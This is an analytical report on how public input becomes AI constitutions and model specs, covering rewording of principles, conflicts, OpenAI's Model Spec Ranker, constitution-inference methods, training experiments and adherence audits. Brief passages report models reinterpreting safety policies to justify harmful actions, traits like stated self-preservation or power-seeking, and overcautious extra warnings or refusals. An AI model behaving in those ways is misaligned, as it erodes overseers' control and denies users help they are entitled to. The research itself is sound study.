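After a statement passes the vote, someone still has to turn it into an instruction that training software can apply. They decide how general to make the instruction, whether to phrase it as a goal or a prohibition, and what should happen when it conflicts with another instruction. These choices matter because the developer trains the model on the edited sentence rather than on what the participant wrote.

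### From a statement to a comparison

In Constitutional AI, a feedback model uses a principle to choose between two answers, so principles typically take the form "Choose the response that is more X." Participants in the Anthropic exercise wrote statements about what the AI should or shouldn't do, which Huang and colleagues found was clearer for participants. The researchers then rewrote each statement by hand to begin "Choose the response that…" and tried to change as little else as possible.

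| Statement | Wording after "Choose the response that" |
|---|---|
| "AI should be respectful" | "is most respectful" |
| "AI should be humanity's helpers and be an assistant to all human beings" | "most acts as humanity's helpers and as an assistant to all human beings" |

Even these light edits change the meaning. Someone who writes that AI should be respectful is probably setting a minimum standard that two polite answers would both meet. Under the template, the more respectful answer wins, so training could reward extra apologies and deference that nobody asked for.

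The statement about humanity's helpers describes a role for AI in the world, but a principle is used to choose the better of two answers to one person's question. Given this statement as a principle, the feedback model might choose the answer that helps that user more, or the one that takes more account of everyone else. The two answers could differ when a user wants something that would hurt other people.

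Rewording a prohibition as a comparison also changes what it requires. If "AI should not say racist things" becomes a request for the least racist response, the principle still favors one of two racist answers and gives no guidance when both answers are harmless. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this rewording, like merging and selection, could make the principles a less valid record of the public's preferences.

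### Vague principles

Two other principles in the public constitution call for the "most acceptable" response and the "most worthwhile" one. "Acceptable" could mean acceptable to the user, to most Americans or to Anthropic, and the feedback model has to choose an answer anyway. When a principle is picked at random, it is one of these two about 2.7% of the time.

Feedback models rarely fail to pick between two answers. In *Beyond Preferences*, GPT-4.1 mini compared about 4,000 pairs of answers for each of two constitutions, using a randomly picked principle each time. It failed to decide in only 24 cases for one constitution and 26 for the other. The prompts came from a set designed to provoke unsafe answers, but many of the principles were about things like clear structure. So a vague or irrelevant principle still produces training data, and the feedback model's own tendencies probably determine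 much of that data.

OpenAI has a useful test for rules in the Model Spec. A reader should be able to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader would recognize as clearly following or breaking the rule. "Most acceptable" fails this test. OpenAI considers even "be honest" a good value but not a complete procedure for making decisions.

However, to turn "acceptable" into something that two readers would apply the same way, an editor has to invent a standard that no participant wrote. Staying close to participants' words makes a principle easier to trace but leaves more of the judgment to the feedback model. With more precise wording, the editor makes that judgment instead, and other people can at least read it and disagree. More precise wording seems better if the editor can check it with participants.

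### One comment, several possible rules

The comment about the father's pills could become any of these principles:

| Choose the response that… | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| is most honest | Loses the complaint about warnings |
| contains the fewest warnings | Could reward leaving out a warning about a dangerous drug interaction |
| is most direct | Could reward a confident answer that hides uncertainty |
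| states uncertainty plainly and omits warnings irrelevant to the question | Combines two ideas that may favor different answers |

The last version is closest to the comment but still goes beyond it. The writer mentioned only medicine, and may not feel the same about warnings on legal or financial questions. The editor can't tell from a single comment how far the rule should extend, and needs other comments or a follow-up question.

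OpenAI gives several reasons for writing specific rules. A model rarely has full information about a user's situation, and specific guidance makes its behavior more predictable across similar prompts. A single rule to be helpful and safe would leave every boundary to the model, and people would have no written boundary to debate.

Specific rules also go out of date. The Spec once advised models to show their work before answering problems that required calculation, but newer models learn this through reinforcement learning. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update removed guidance written for models that predate reasoning.

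The choice between positive and negative wording matters because the two versions of a principle rarely require exactly the same behavior. "Be direct" and "don't add warnings" overlap, but an answer can satisfy either one and violate the other. Huang and colleagues found that over half of the public's principles encouraged something desirable, while Anthropic's constitution focused more on discouraging bad behavior. Whether such differences affect the trained model is an empirical question.

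Splitting a principle into single ideas makes each one easier to apply, but if principles are picked at random, it also gives the subject more weight, because more principles then cover it. Keeping the ideas together avoids this, but leaves the feedback model to weigh them without instructions when, for example, one answer is franker and the other has fewer warnings.

### When principles conflict

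The original Constitutional AI method has no procedure for resolving conflicts between principles. The software applies one principle to each comparison, so it never weighs two conflicting principles against each other. In the public constitution, for example, principle 73 would probably favor an answer about the pills that expresses uncertainty, while principle 68 could favor a refusal.

If the software picks two conflicting principles equally often, their effects roughly cancel out. Other principles, such as those on helpfulness or avoiding harm, then determine which answer the model learns to prefer. The outcome depends on how many of them favor each answer, although nobody chose those numbers with this conflict in mind.

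The Model Spec assigns each rule an authority level to resolve conflicts. Since September 2025, the levels have been, from highest to lowest, root, system, developer, user and guideline. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-level one. For example, a user can't override the safety rule against help with making a bomb, but can ask for a humorous insult despite a default rule against abuse.

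Authority levels can't resolve every conflict, so OpenAI resolves some in the rules themselves. In the rule against lying, for example, OpenAI notes the possible conflict with warmth and instructs the model to be polite but not tell white lies. Short examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers show other boundaries. OpenAI reports that its staff can often reach consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely enough to see what they disagree about.

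The public had little chance to do the same. Anthropic's participants voted on one statement at a time, and OpenAI acknowledges that its participants judged differences in behavior without weighing principles against each other. They could favor allowing erotica, for example, without considering children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot. An organizer who wants public guidance on such conflicts has to ask about them directly.

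### The Model Spec Ranker

The prompts in OpenAI's 2025 exercise included a request for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini, with explicit language allowed. For each prompt, the researchers generated three candidate answers to represent different realistic opinions on how best to respond, and added a fourth from GPT-4o. Participants ranked these answers, and so did the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to apply the Spec. With GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

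The 80% figure compares people with one model's reading of the Spec, not with the Spec itself. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that the model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. Readers could interpret "generally" in many ways and so rank the answers differently. Earlier training on human preference data also probably influences how the ranker interprets the Spec, OpenAI thinks.

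These effects could push the figure in either direction. Suppose agreement means putting two answers in the same order.

- A perfect reader of the Spec would agree with people on 90% of pairs, but the ranker makes random mistakes on one pair in eight. Measured agreement is 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 80%.
- A perfect reader would agree with people on only 70% of pairs, but the ranker sides with people in a third of the remaining cases because of its earlier training. Measured agreement is 0.7 + 0.3 / 3 = 80%.

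The Spec is closer to public opinion than it appears in one case and further from it in the other. One could check this by having the same model rank the answers without the Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, we could learn little about the Spec from that figure. OpenAI recommends testing other base models in future work, and outsiders could try this too, using its published data.

Agreement also depends on the candidate answers. If one of the four is obviously bad, nearly everyone will rank it last, which raises agreement without testing any disputed rule. But agreement could never have reached 100%, because no single ranking can fully match people who disagree with each other.

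### Two ways of proposing changes

OpenAI tried two methods for turning the disagreements into proposals.

In the automated loop, a reasoning model examined cases where participants' rankings differed from the ranker's, along with the participants' explanations. It then proposed changes to the Spec, and the ranker tested whether each change improved agreement with participants. One version processed large batches of conversations, which made broad patterns easier to spot, while another processed one conversation at a time, which left more room for subtle issues. The two versions' proposals overlapped substantially.

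In the human-first loop, a researcher reviewed the preferences as a whole and wrote the proposals. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' explanations supported the intent of each proposal, contradicted it or didn't address it. In one conversation, the researcher recognized that participants would want the model to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated loop missed. But one researcher can't read everything as the number of participants grows.

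Another weakness of the automated loop is that the same ranker identifies the disagreements and tests the solutions. A proposed sentence might succeed because it corrects the ranker's misreading of a rule that people already agree with. OpenAI acknowledges that the results can change with the base model. A fairer test would use a different ranker and participants whose answers were not used to produce the proposal.

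The human-first loop still has the problem of generalizing. Someone who writes "it should just write the speech" has supported one answer to one request, but may not support a rule covering every political speech. OpenAI describes the step from such explanations to a general change as "not an exact science".

### What OpenAI changed and what it set aside

OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals in light of safety policy, product changes already under way, and practical questions such as whether a model could reliably infer what a user intended. They also considered risks they couldn't identify from the data, and the research team revised the proposals by hand during these discussions. OpenAI distinguished clarifications, where participants wanted something the existing principles already supported, from changes to the principles themselves.

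OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the results, lists one change that OpenAI adopted and two proposals that it did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) lists the same three. The adopted change concerned political content and appears in the Spec dated October 27 (OpenAI, 2025). The table compares that version with the one dated February 12 (OpenAI, 2025).

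| | February 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted content | "general persuasive political content" | Political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience" |
| Subjects | Includes support for or criticism of a politician, party or campaign | Any political topic or subject, including a politician, party or campaign |
| Main limit | No exploiting a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them | The same |
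| Example: a persuasive speech for a candidate | Allowed | Allowed |
| Example: a letter exploiting a neighbor's insecurities | Refuse | Refuse, but offer an untargeted letter |

The change is a clarification, as OpenAI called it. The model could already write a persuasive speech for a candidate, and the new wording mainly explains what "general" meant. OwnYourAI's shortened version of the old rule omits the part about politicians, parties and campaigns, which makes the change look larger than it was. The offer of an untargeted letter probably came from a separate change to how OpenAI's models refuse requests, which the release notes list in the same update as the public-input changes.

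Many participants also wanted the model to write political content tailored to particular people. OpenAI declined to allow this because of the risk of large-scale individualized political targeting, and the October Spec still prohibits it. One example in the Spec shows why rankings of single conversations are limited evidence here. A 41-year-old father asks the model to argue him out of voting for a candidate. The model may give general arguments but not personalized persuasion, because otherwise anyone could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A participant who saw only the father's request might reasonably find that limit unhelpful.

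That is a good reason not to follow the rankings automatically, but it doesn't show that the public would reject the proposal after hearing about the risk. OpenAI could have explained the concern to some participants and asked them again. The company does say that more consequential changes need more deliberation and expert input.

The other proposal, which a large share of participants supported, was to allow erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed with the direction but wanted to do more research and product work first. In the February Spec, it had already said that many users and developers had asked for a "grown-up mode" and that it was exploring one. The October version still restricted erotica to specific contexts, such as educational or medical ones.

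Of the three proposals in these accounts, OpenAI adopted only the one that left its policy intact. But the list may be incomplete. In its release notes, OpenAI credits the process with "several other improvements" in the Spec update of September 12, 2025, but doesn't identify them. An outsider can compare the old and new text, but can't tell which of the remaining changes came from the public.

OpenAI did not check its final proposals with participants, and says its interpretation may not perfectly match what they intended. Asking them about the rule on political content would have been fairly easy, since the change was only a couple of sentences long.

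### Inferring principles from preferences

Researchers have also tried to extract principles from preference data, in which a person sees two answers to a prompt and marks the better one. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues introduced Inverse Constitutional AI to do this in 2025. As *Beyond Preferences* describes it, a language model suggests principles that could explain each choice, then software groups similar suggestions and takes one from each group. The method then scores these principles by how well they predict people's choices across the whole dataset.

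Writing the principle is difficult because many principles can explain the same choice. *Beyond Preferences* gives an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" In one answer, the AI asks the user to rephrase in English. In the other, which is longer, it offers help and asks what the two invented words mean. An annotator preferred the longer answer, so a model might infer that people want more detail. But the annotator's written explanation was about tone. The annotator found the shorter answer a little snarky and dismissive.

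*Beyond Preferences* introduces Grounded Constitutional AI, a method that uses both such explanations and general statements about how AI should behave. It includes the general statements because people comparing ordinary answers may not mention a serious but rare danger. In the paper's data, about 0.7% of the explanations touched on fairness, compared with 11.5% of the general statements. For tone, the figures were 3.6% and 25.5%. The two datasets came from different people and tasks, but the gaps suggest that neither kind of input can replace the other.

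The method has four steps.

1. A language model rewrites each explanation or general statement as one or more principles.
2. Software embeds the principles and clusters them. For explanations, it uses a similarity threshold. For general statements, it uses a method meant to represent different groups of values fairly.
3. A language model summarizes the most central principles in each cluster.
4. The software scores the summaries and takes equal numbers from the two sources. In the study, it took five from each.

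Interpretation begins in the first step. The instructions tell the model to leave out specific details and express the larger idea, so it would drop the father's pills and might also drop the page of warnings. In a published example, a participant asked for an AI that is friendly, avoids vile responses, remembers past conversations and is always respectful. The three resulting principles leave out respect. The participant also wrote "do not show me" about vile responses, and this became a rule about what AI should provide to anyone.

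A principle can also omit how strongly a person felt. One annotator called an answer "slightly better" because it included a more detailed plan, and the model turned this into an instruction to provide a clear and detailed plan.

Scoring favors some ideas over others. For principles based on explanations, the formula is:

score = correct predictions / (relevant comparisons + 9)

The added 9 penalizes principles that rarely apply. A principle that is relevant to nine comparisons and right every time scores 9/18 = 0.50, while one that is relevant to 900 and right on 70% of them scores 630/909 = 0.69. A principle with perfect accuracy would have to be relevant to at least 21 comparisons to beat the second score. The penalty protects against lucky guesses, but it also lowers the score of a principle that correctly interprets an unusual request.

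For general statements, the score uses the closeness of the principles in a cluster as a proxy for consensus. Three people who used nearly identical words could therefore outrank 200 who expressed the same concern in different ways.

### Whether people liked the results

The researchers recruited 101 people to evaluate the results. Of these, 51 compared a ten-principle constitution from the grounded method with one from Inverse Constitutional AI.

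| Question | Preferred grounded | Preferred inverse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal preference | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| Governing AI for the US population | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |
| Acceptability to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |

The other 50 people rated individual principles without seeing either constitution as a whole. They scored the inverse method's principles slightly higher on all nine measures, though most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. The clearest difference was for fairness, about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

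*Beyond Preferences* concludes that the combination of principles in a constitution matters, as well as the quality of each one. The two lists support this. All ten of the inverse method's principles are about answering clearly, politely and in detail. Few people would object to any one of them, but together they omit accuracy, harm and bias, all of which the grounded constitution covers. Participants mentioned factual accuracy more often than any other reason for their preferences.

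The comparison doesn't show how much the written explanations helped, because the grounded method also had the general statements, which the inverse method never used. Those statements probably supplied many of the ethical principles that participants liked. Comparing the inverse method with a version of the grounded method that used only the explanations would separate the two effects.

The grounded constitution also contains conflicting principles. One favors natural expression over rigid structure, while another favors detailed, step-by-step instructions. The method doesn't rank them, so a feedback model's choice in each comparison would again depend on which principle the software picked.

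### Who could object to an interpretation

The routes differ in where the largest act of interpretation takes place, and in who has the evidence to challenge it.

| Route | What people supplied | Largest act of interpretation | Who could best object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's exercise | Statements and votes | Researchers merge and reword statements | Participants, by comparing their words with the principle |
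| OpenAI's automated loop | Rankings and explanations | A model applies the Spec and proposes changes | The Spec's writers, who know what they meant |
| OpenAI's human-first loop | Rankings and explanations | A researcher generalizes from cases | Participants, if they saw the proposed rule |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | Choices between answers | A model guesses the reasons | Annotators, but only from memory |
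| Grounded Constitutional AI | Choices, explanations and general statements | A model generalizes and summarizes | Annotators, by pointing to their explanations |

Anthropic's route is the easiest to challenge because a participant can compare a statement directly with a principle. A participant in OpenAI's exercise would have to work out how rankings of a few answers contributed to a sentence about political content. OpenAI's internal reviewers knew what the Spec was intended to mean, but they couldn't check the hundreds of thousands of rankings that the proposal stage required. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people find those parts harder to interpret.

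People who have the evidence to object to a principle also need an opportunity to do so. *Beyond Preferences* presents its constitutions only as candidates and warns that its scores aren't valid expressions of support because they apply to principles that the original contributors never saw. It recommends that developers use the principles only after the people a model will affect have discussed and ratified them.

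## How far a different set of principles changes the model

A value can reach the constitution intact and still have no effect on the model. The training prompts may never involve it, the feedback model may interpret it differently, or the model may already have behaved that way. A few experiments have swapped one set of principles for another, and other studies have checked models against the documents their developers publish.

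### Two models and two constitutions

Huang and colleagues varied only the constitution between their two models. Both models had the same data, settings, number of training steps and random seeds, which fix the random parts of training. Anthropic made both the size of Claude Instant so that it could work quickly and stay within its computing budget.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
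|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School math (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

Elo scores come from head-to-head comparisons by paid raters. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the higher-scoring model about 53% of the time.

Huang and colleagues label the harmlessness row "harmfulness" in their table and "harmlessness" in their text, where they conclude from it that people found Anthropic's version slightly more helpful. Raters chose the answer they preferred, so a higher score most likely means more harmless, and "helpful" looks like a mistake. Huang and colleagues call the gap only just statistically significant, but even that may be an overstatement, because with 500 simple win-or-lose comparisons for each pair of models, the 95% margin on a gap would be about ±25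 points. Their overall conclusion, that raters found little difference, is the safest one to cite.

The clearest difference was in social bias, where the public model was less biased on all nine dimensions of the BBQ test. The test asks about people in situations that leave out the information needed to answer, and measures whether the model relies on a stereotype instead. Huang and colleagues think the principle on accessibility may explain the comparatively large improvement for disability. But training rarely used that principle, and most prompts presumably had nothing to do with disability. General caution could also explain the result, since "can't tell" is the unbiased answer when information is missing, and principle 68 discourages answers the AI isn't confident in.

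On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with Americans' answers to opinion surveys, the public model matched every political group's answers less closely than the other model, by 2 to 3 percentage points. Huang and colleagues believe this is because the public model declined to give opinions more often, which makes its answers less like human ones.

The models also differed in individual answers. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had read both constitutions and written the prompts to bring out such differences, so the examples don't show how often the models differ in ordinary use.

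### One training run per constitution

Huang and colleagues describe one model per constitution and no repeat runs. Another run on the same constitution might have given noticeably different scores. Using the same seeds doesn't remove chance, because once the constitutions lead to different training examples, the runs diverge and small accidental differences can build up.

This makes the result on bias less impressive than nine out of nine suggests. The nine scores come from the same pair of models, so a single accident of training could have moved them all the same way. The gap on OpinionQA has the same problem. If repeat runs varied with a standard deviation of just one percentage point, two runs on the same constitution could easily differ by up to 2.8 points.

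Huang and colleagues included the commercial model Claude Instant 1.2 for reference, and its scores give a rough idea of how much factors other than the constitution can matter. The public model was less biased than Claude Instant on only six of the nine dimensions. On the other three, Claude Instant did at least as well as the public model, and therefore better than the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. Anthropic used that constitution for its Claude models, so other differences in training apparently changed these three scores at least as much as the choice of constitution did.

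About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, which limited how much the models could differ. Two constitutions made from the same comments would probably overlap more. If a study with one run per constitution can barely detect the effect of using the public's principles instead of a company's, it has little chance of detecting the effect of a different merging rule.

### Which principles a trained model follows

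*C3AI* tested principles one at a time, before and after training. In the first part, Llama-3-8B, a small open model, used each of 185 principles to choose between paired answers that people had already compared. Its choices matched theirs 57.8% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. The best principle reached 62.5% and the worst 51.1%.

Positively worded principles had 27% higher odds of matching people's choices than negatively worded ones. The paper describes them as 27% more likely to match, but odds aren't probabilities. If a negatively worded principle matched 55% of the time, a positively worded one with 27% higher odds would match about 61% of the time. Principles about actions did slightly better than those about character traits.

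The researchers then trained one model on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on 15 of them. For each principle, a judge model compared the trained model's answers to 300 prompts with its answers before this training. A win rate of 50% means no change, and the margin of error is about 6 points.

| Principle | Wording | Among the 15? | Win rate, 58 principles | Win rate, 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
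| Non-aggression | Negative | Yes | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Caution with medical advice | Negative | No | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Minimal assumptions | Negative | No | 60.3% | 64.3% |
| Friendly response | Positive | No | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Humanity first | Positive | Yes | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Ethical sensitivity | Negative | Yes | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Average of all 58 | | | 45.5% | 45.9% |

In this study, eight of the ten principles with the highest win rates were worded negatively, and eight of the ten with the lowest were worded positively. This could be a concern for the public constitution, whose principles are mostly positive. But the wording may not explain the difference, because the positive principles were often about broad ideals and the negative ones about specific kinds of caution, and the study didn't train models on the same principle worded both ways. The training conversations were also about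 avoiding harm, so it isn't surprising that the models became more cautious and less friendly.

The model trained on 15 principles followed the principle on medical advice about as well as the other model, even though only the other model was trained on it. The 15 principles did include one on ethical sensitivity, but according to the judge, the model followed it less after training. So a principle's presence in the text was a poor predictor of whether the model followed it. On average, the judge slightly preferred the answers from before training.

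The model based on the 15 principles also did about as well on safety tests as the model based on all 58. It scored higher on resisting attempts to get around its safeguards (0.68 against 0.58) and almost the same on refusing misuse (0.69 against 0.70). General knowledge and math scores hardly differed. These are again comparisons between single models.

To choose the 15, the researchers recorded which answers each principle favored, linked principles that led to similar choices, and removed redundant ones. Analysts could use this method to check their merges, because the wording of two principles may not show whether they have the same effect. The result depends on the conversations sampled. If none included questions about medicine, a principle against unnecessary medical warnings would have nothing to apply to and could easily look redundant.

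### General and specific principles

In an earlier Anthropic study, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) examined whether a model needs a list of principles at all. They wrote principles against five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation, and nine versions of a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They then trained two preference models on the same questions and answers, so that only the principles differed.

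The specific principles worked a little better for the traits they named, but the general ones came close on several. The general principles did worst on a model's insistence on its own identity, perhaps because this trait has little obvious connection with the good of humanity. There, the preference model chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. The general principles seemed to work only in the largest model tested, which had 175 billion parameters. Kundu and colleagues concluded that specific principles still give finer control.

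With the general principles held fixed, a broader set of training questions produced a preference model that was better at recognizing harmful answers. A developer could therefore keep a public principle word for word but weaken its effect by choosing questions that rarely involve it. Huang and colleagues used the same harmlessness prompts for both constitutions, and acknowledge that prompts suited to the public's principles might have been better.

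If a capable model can work out common rules from a general one, removing one of several principles against cruelty probably changes its behavior little. But a model can't infer from "do what's best for humanity" that people want fewer medical warnings, and it might infer the opposite. Specific wording probably matters most for unusual or disputed requests, which merging and selection tend to remove.

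A public principle that requires what a model already does will have little visible effect, even if training works perfectly. *MedConstBench* (2026) gives some support for this from medical ethics. It compared ten models under four constitutions. Scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, were already high and barely changed, while scores for justice and for respecting patients' autonomy started lower and changed the most.

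The reasons behind a principle can also affect behavior. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues trained two models on documents about different specifications, then on identical examples of cheese preferences. One specification attributed the preferences to affordability and the other to support for American products and culture. The first model then preferred affordable options in art and transportation, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

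In a further test, Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with versions that added either explanations or more detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful behavior in new situations. With bare rules, one model reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. Subrules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. This is a good reason to keep the explanations people give. An analyst who reduces the comment about the father's pills to "be direct" removes context that might help a model apply the request sensibly.

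### How closely models follow published documents

Adherence studies measure whether a model's answers comply with a written document. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models and used each developer's own model to judge its answers. Anthropic's model complied with its developer's principles 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

Low scores can reflect the wording of the rule. Under one OpenAI rule, the model should help prevent imminent harm, but also give a disclaimer and only generic advice. The judges marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR, although CPR could save the person's life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the rule's narrow wording rather than its evident purpose. A feedback model could make the same mistake in training, and the trained model would learn to give the disclaimer.

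In March 2026, OpenAI published its own compliance figures in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), based on 596 prompts covering the text-only parts of the Model Spec. Scores ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, so it may have favored its own. Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because these don't reflect how important or common each situation is. Anthropic now includes adherence to Claude's constitution in its automated behavioral audit and reports that Claude Opus 5 scores particularly high.

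OpenAI's Model Spec gives no clear right answer in many situations. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated requests that forced a choice between two values. Where the answers of five OpenAI models differed most, a majority of three judge models found that all five violated the Spec in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% where the answers differed least. Zhang and colleagues traced many of these failures to contradictions and ambiguities in the Spec. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time.

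Even high adherence to a document doesn't show that the document caused the behavior. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) tested models on both OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution. GPT-4o scored 12.3 points higher on Claude's Constitution than on the Model Spec. Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with no connection to OpenAI or Anthropic, also scored higher on Claude's Constitution, which suggests that the Model Spec is harder to satisfy.

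After adjusting for difficulty, Rhodes and Singer found that two Claude models scored 3.8 and 2.5 points better on their own developer's document, and GPT-4o scored 2.7 points worse. None of these differences was clearly distinguishable from zero. This is weak evidence about the effect of training on a document, because the version of GPT-4o they tested was 16 months older than the Spec they used. The results still show why an adherence score needs a comparison with models trained on something else. Comparisons between models are also safer than absolute scores, because changing the judge moved one model's score by as much as 22 points but hardly affected the order of the models.

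### The missing experiment

None of these studies coded and merged the same public input in different ways and then trained models on the resulting constitutions. The statements and votes released from the Anthropic exercise would be a good starting point for a study that does.

Researchers could combine two coding rules (one category per comment, or several) with two merging rules (strict or loose) to produce four constitutions. They would keep moderation, the cut-off and the template for principles the same. If two independent teams each produced all four constitutions, the experiment would also show whether the rules matter more than who applies them.

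Three more constitutions would help in interpreting the results:

- a paraphrase of one of the eight, to measure the effect of wording alone
- Anthropic's constitution, as an example of a larger difference
- one of the eight with an added principle against routine medical warnings, to check that training can change this behavior at all

Each constitution would need several training runs with different seeds. Li and colleagues used four seeds for their main results, so this is feasible with small models. If s is the standard deviation between runs on the same constitution, and each constitution has r runs, the 95% margin for a difference between two constitutions is about:

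1.96 × s × √(2/r)

Suppose the outcome is the share of medical answers with an unnecessary warning, and s, the standard deviation between training runs on the same constitution, is 3 percentage points. The 95% margin of error for the difference between two constitutions is then 8.3 points with one run per constitution and 3.7 with five. Testing more prompts doesn't reduce this margin. With only one run per constitution, researchers can't estimate s.

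Five runs for each of 11 constitutions would mean training 55 models. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a recipe for gpt-oss-20b, an open model small enough to make this feasible. The model is trained on documents that describe the constitution, then on answers consistent with it, and finally with 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which a judge model checks answers against the constitution. But a judge model given the whole constitution may not give an idea extra weight when it appears three times. To test the effect of leaving duplicates in, at least some runs should pick principles at random, as in the original method.

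The test prompts should include a random sample of ordinary requests, to show how often users would notice a difference, and a separate set on which the constitutions disagree, to show whether the model learned the disputed principle. Human raters shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. Researchers could also measure whether each model moved toward its own constitution in particular. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) does this by subtracting a model's average shift toward other ethical outlooks from its shift toward the expected one. In that study, a model with a duty-based constitution didn't shift toward duty-based answers after broad training, but shifted by 32 points after narrow training. Researchers should therefore try more than one set of training data before concluding that an interpretive choice has no effect.

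### Cheaper tests

A faster test is to put each constitution in the same model's prompt and compare the answers. This takes hours instead of weeks and can cover dozens of versions. However, the model receives all the principles at once and balances them itself, so the test is a poor measure of the weight each would have in training.

Another option is to have a model choose between the same pairs of answers under each constitution, much as OpenAI's Model Spec Ranker orders answers under the Spec. To imitate the random choice of a principle during training, the model should apply every principle separately to each pair. The share of principles that favor answer A is then the chance that training would label A as better. For 1,000 pairs and 75 principles, this takes 75,000 short judgments.

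Models' judgments about which answer a set of principles favors are noisy. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that a model reading the whole list of principles chose the same answer as a majority vote of the separate principles only 73% of the time. Different models applying the same principle also agreed 73% of the time, compared with 81% within a single model. Researchers should therefore repeat the judgments under one constitution and check whether switching constitutions changes more choices than repetition does. Clifford and colleagues also found that quite different sets of principles can predict people's choices about equally well, so two constitutions with similar accuracy scores aren't necessarily interchangeable.

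A small change in the labels could still have a large effect after training. Suppose candor favors answer A, and the other 74 principles split evenly between A and B. With one principle on candor, A wins 38 of 75 picks, or 50.7%. With three, it wins 40 of 77, or 51.9%. If the other principles leaned slightly toward B, the same small change could turn a narrow loss for A into a narrow win, and reinforcement learning could then turn that slight preference into a habit. Only training can show how often this happens. The label test is most useful for finding the two constitutions that differ most, so researchers can train on those before paying for the other runs.

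## Auditing the process

An audit of a public-input exercise should show whether the finished principles reflect what participants said, and whether other reasonable choices would have led to different principles. No single test can show both. The costs below are rough estimates for an exercise with about 1,000 comments.

| Step | What it can detect | What it can't show | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
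| Keep a full record | Principles with no source, comments dropped without a reason | Whether a decision was right | A few hours to set up, then a little time per decision | Established in survey research, but few projects link principles to comments |
| Recode a sample | Categories that people apply differently | Errors that all coders share | About 10 hours | Established |
| Plant test statements | Ideas that the process loses or reverses | Whether real comments fare as well | Two or three days | Proposal |
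| Run a multiverse analysis | Principles that depend on the team's choices | Which choice is right | A week or more | Established for statistical results, a proposal for constitutions |
| Return the draft to participants | Principles that people don't recognize as theirs | The views of those who don't reply | About $750 to pay 300 people, plus recruitment fees | Established in qualitative research, but the use of decoys is a proposal |

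### The record

To make the process traceable, the team has to keep the original answers, a reason for every deletion and merge, and each version of the codebook. When a language model does some of the work, the team should also save the prompt, model version, settings and raw output, since the provider may later withdraw the model.

For the comment about the father's pills, the record might look like this:

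| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original | Comment 412, in full |
| Split | 412a: say plainly when unsure. 412b: fewer warnings |
| Merge | 412a joins 17 others in statement 31. 412b joins five others in statement 88 |
| Vote | Statement 31 scores 0.81 and passes. Statement 88 scores 0.44 and fails |
| Result | 412a: principle 12. 412b: no principle, because the opinion groups disagreed |

The writer could then see that the complaint about warnings went to a vote and lost. Most of this fits in a spreadsheet, provided the team fills it in as they work.

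*Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) shows that software can keep such a record on a larger scale. The project processed 4,322 submissions to a European Commission consultation on the Digital Fairness Act, a planned consumer law. Its software split attached documents into paragraphs and kept each web-form answer whole. GPT-5 nano, a small language model, then listed the topics in each piece of text and had to support every topic with at least one exact quotation. This produced 15,368 topic labels and 20,951 quotations.

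Each stage saves its output separately and leaves its input unchanged. A filter skips paragraphs that look like noise, such as very short ones or those full of digits, but the software records what it skipped. The record is useful because the filter works poorly on tables, lists of recommendations and short formulaic statements, all of which can contain real requests. The model could add topics beyond the seven in its instructions. It created 1,458 new labels, which the researchers reduced to 224 with software and some manual review. Readers can view both sets and judge, for example, whether "Payment Processor Censorship" and "Payment Processor Pressure" are the same complaint.

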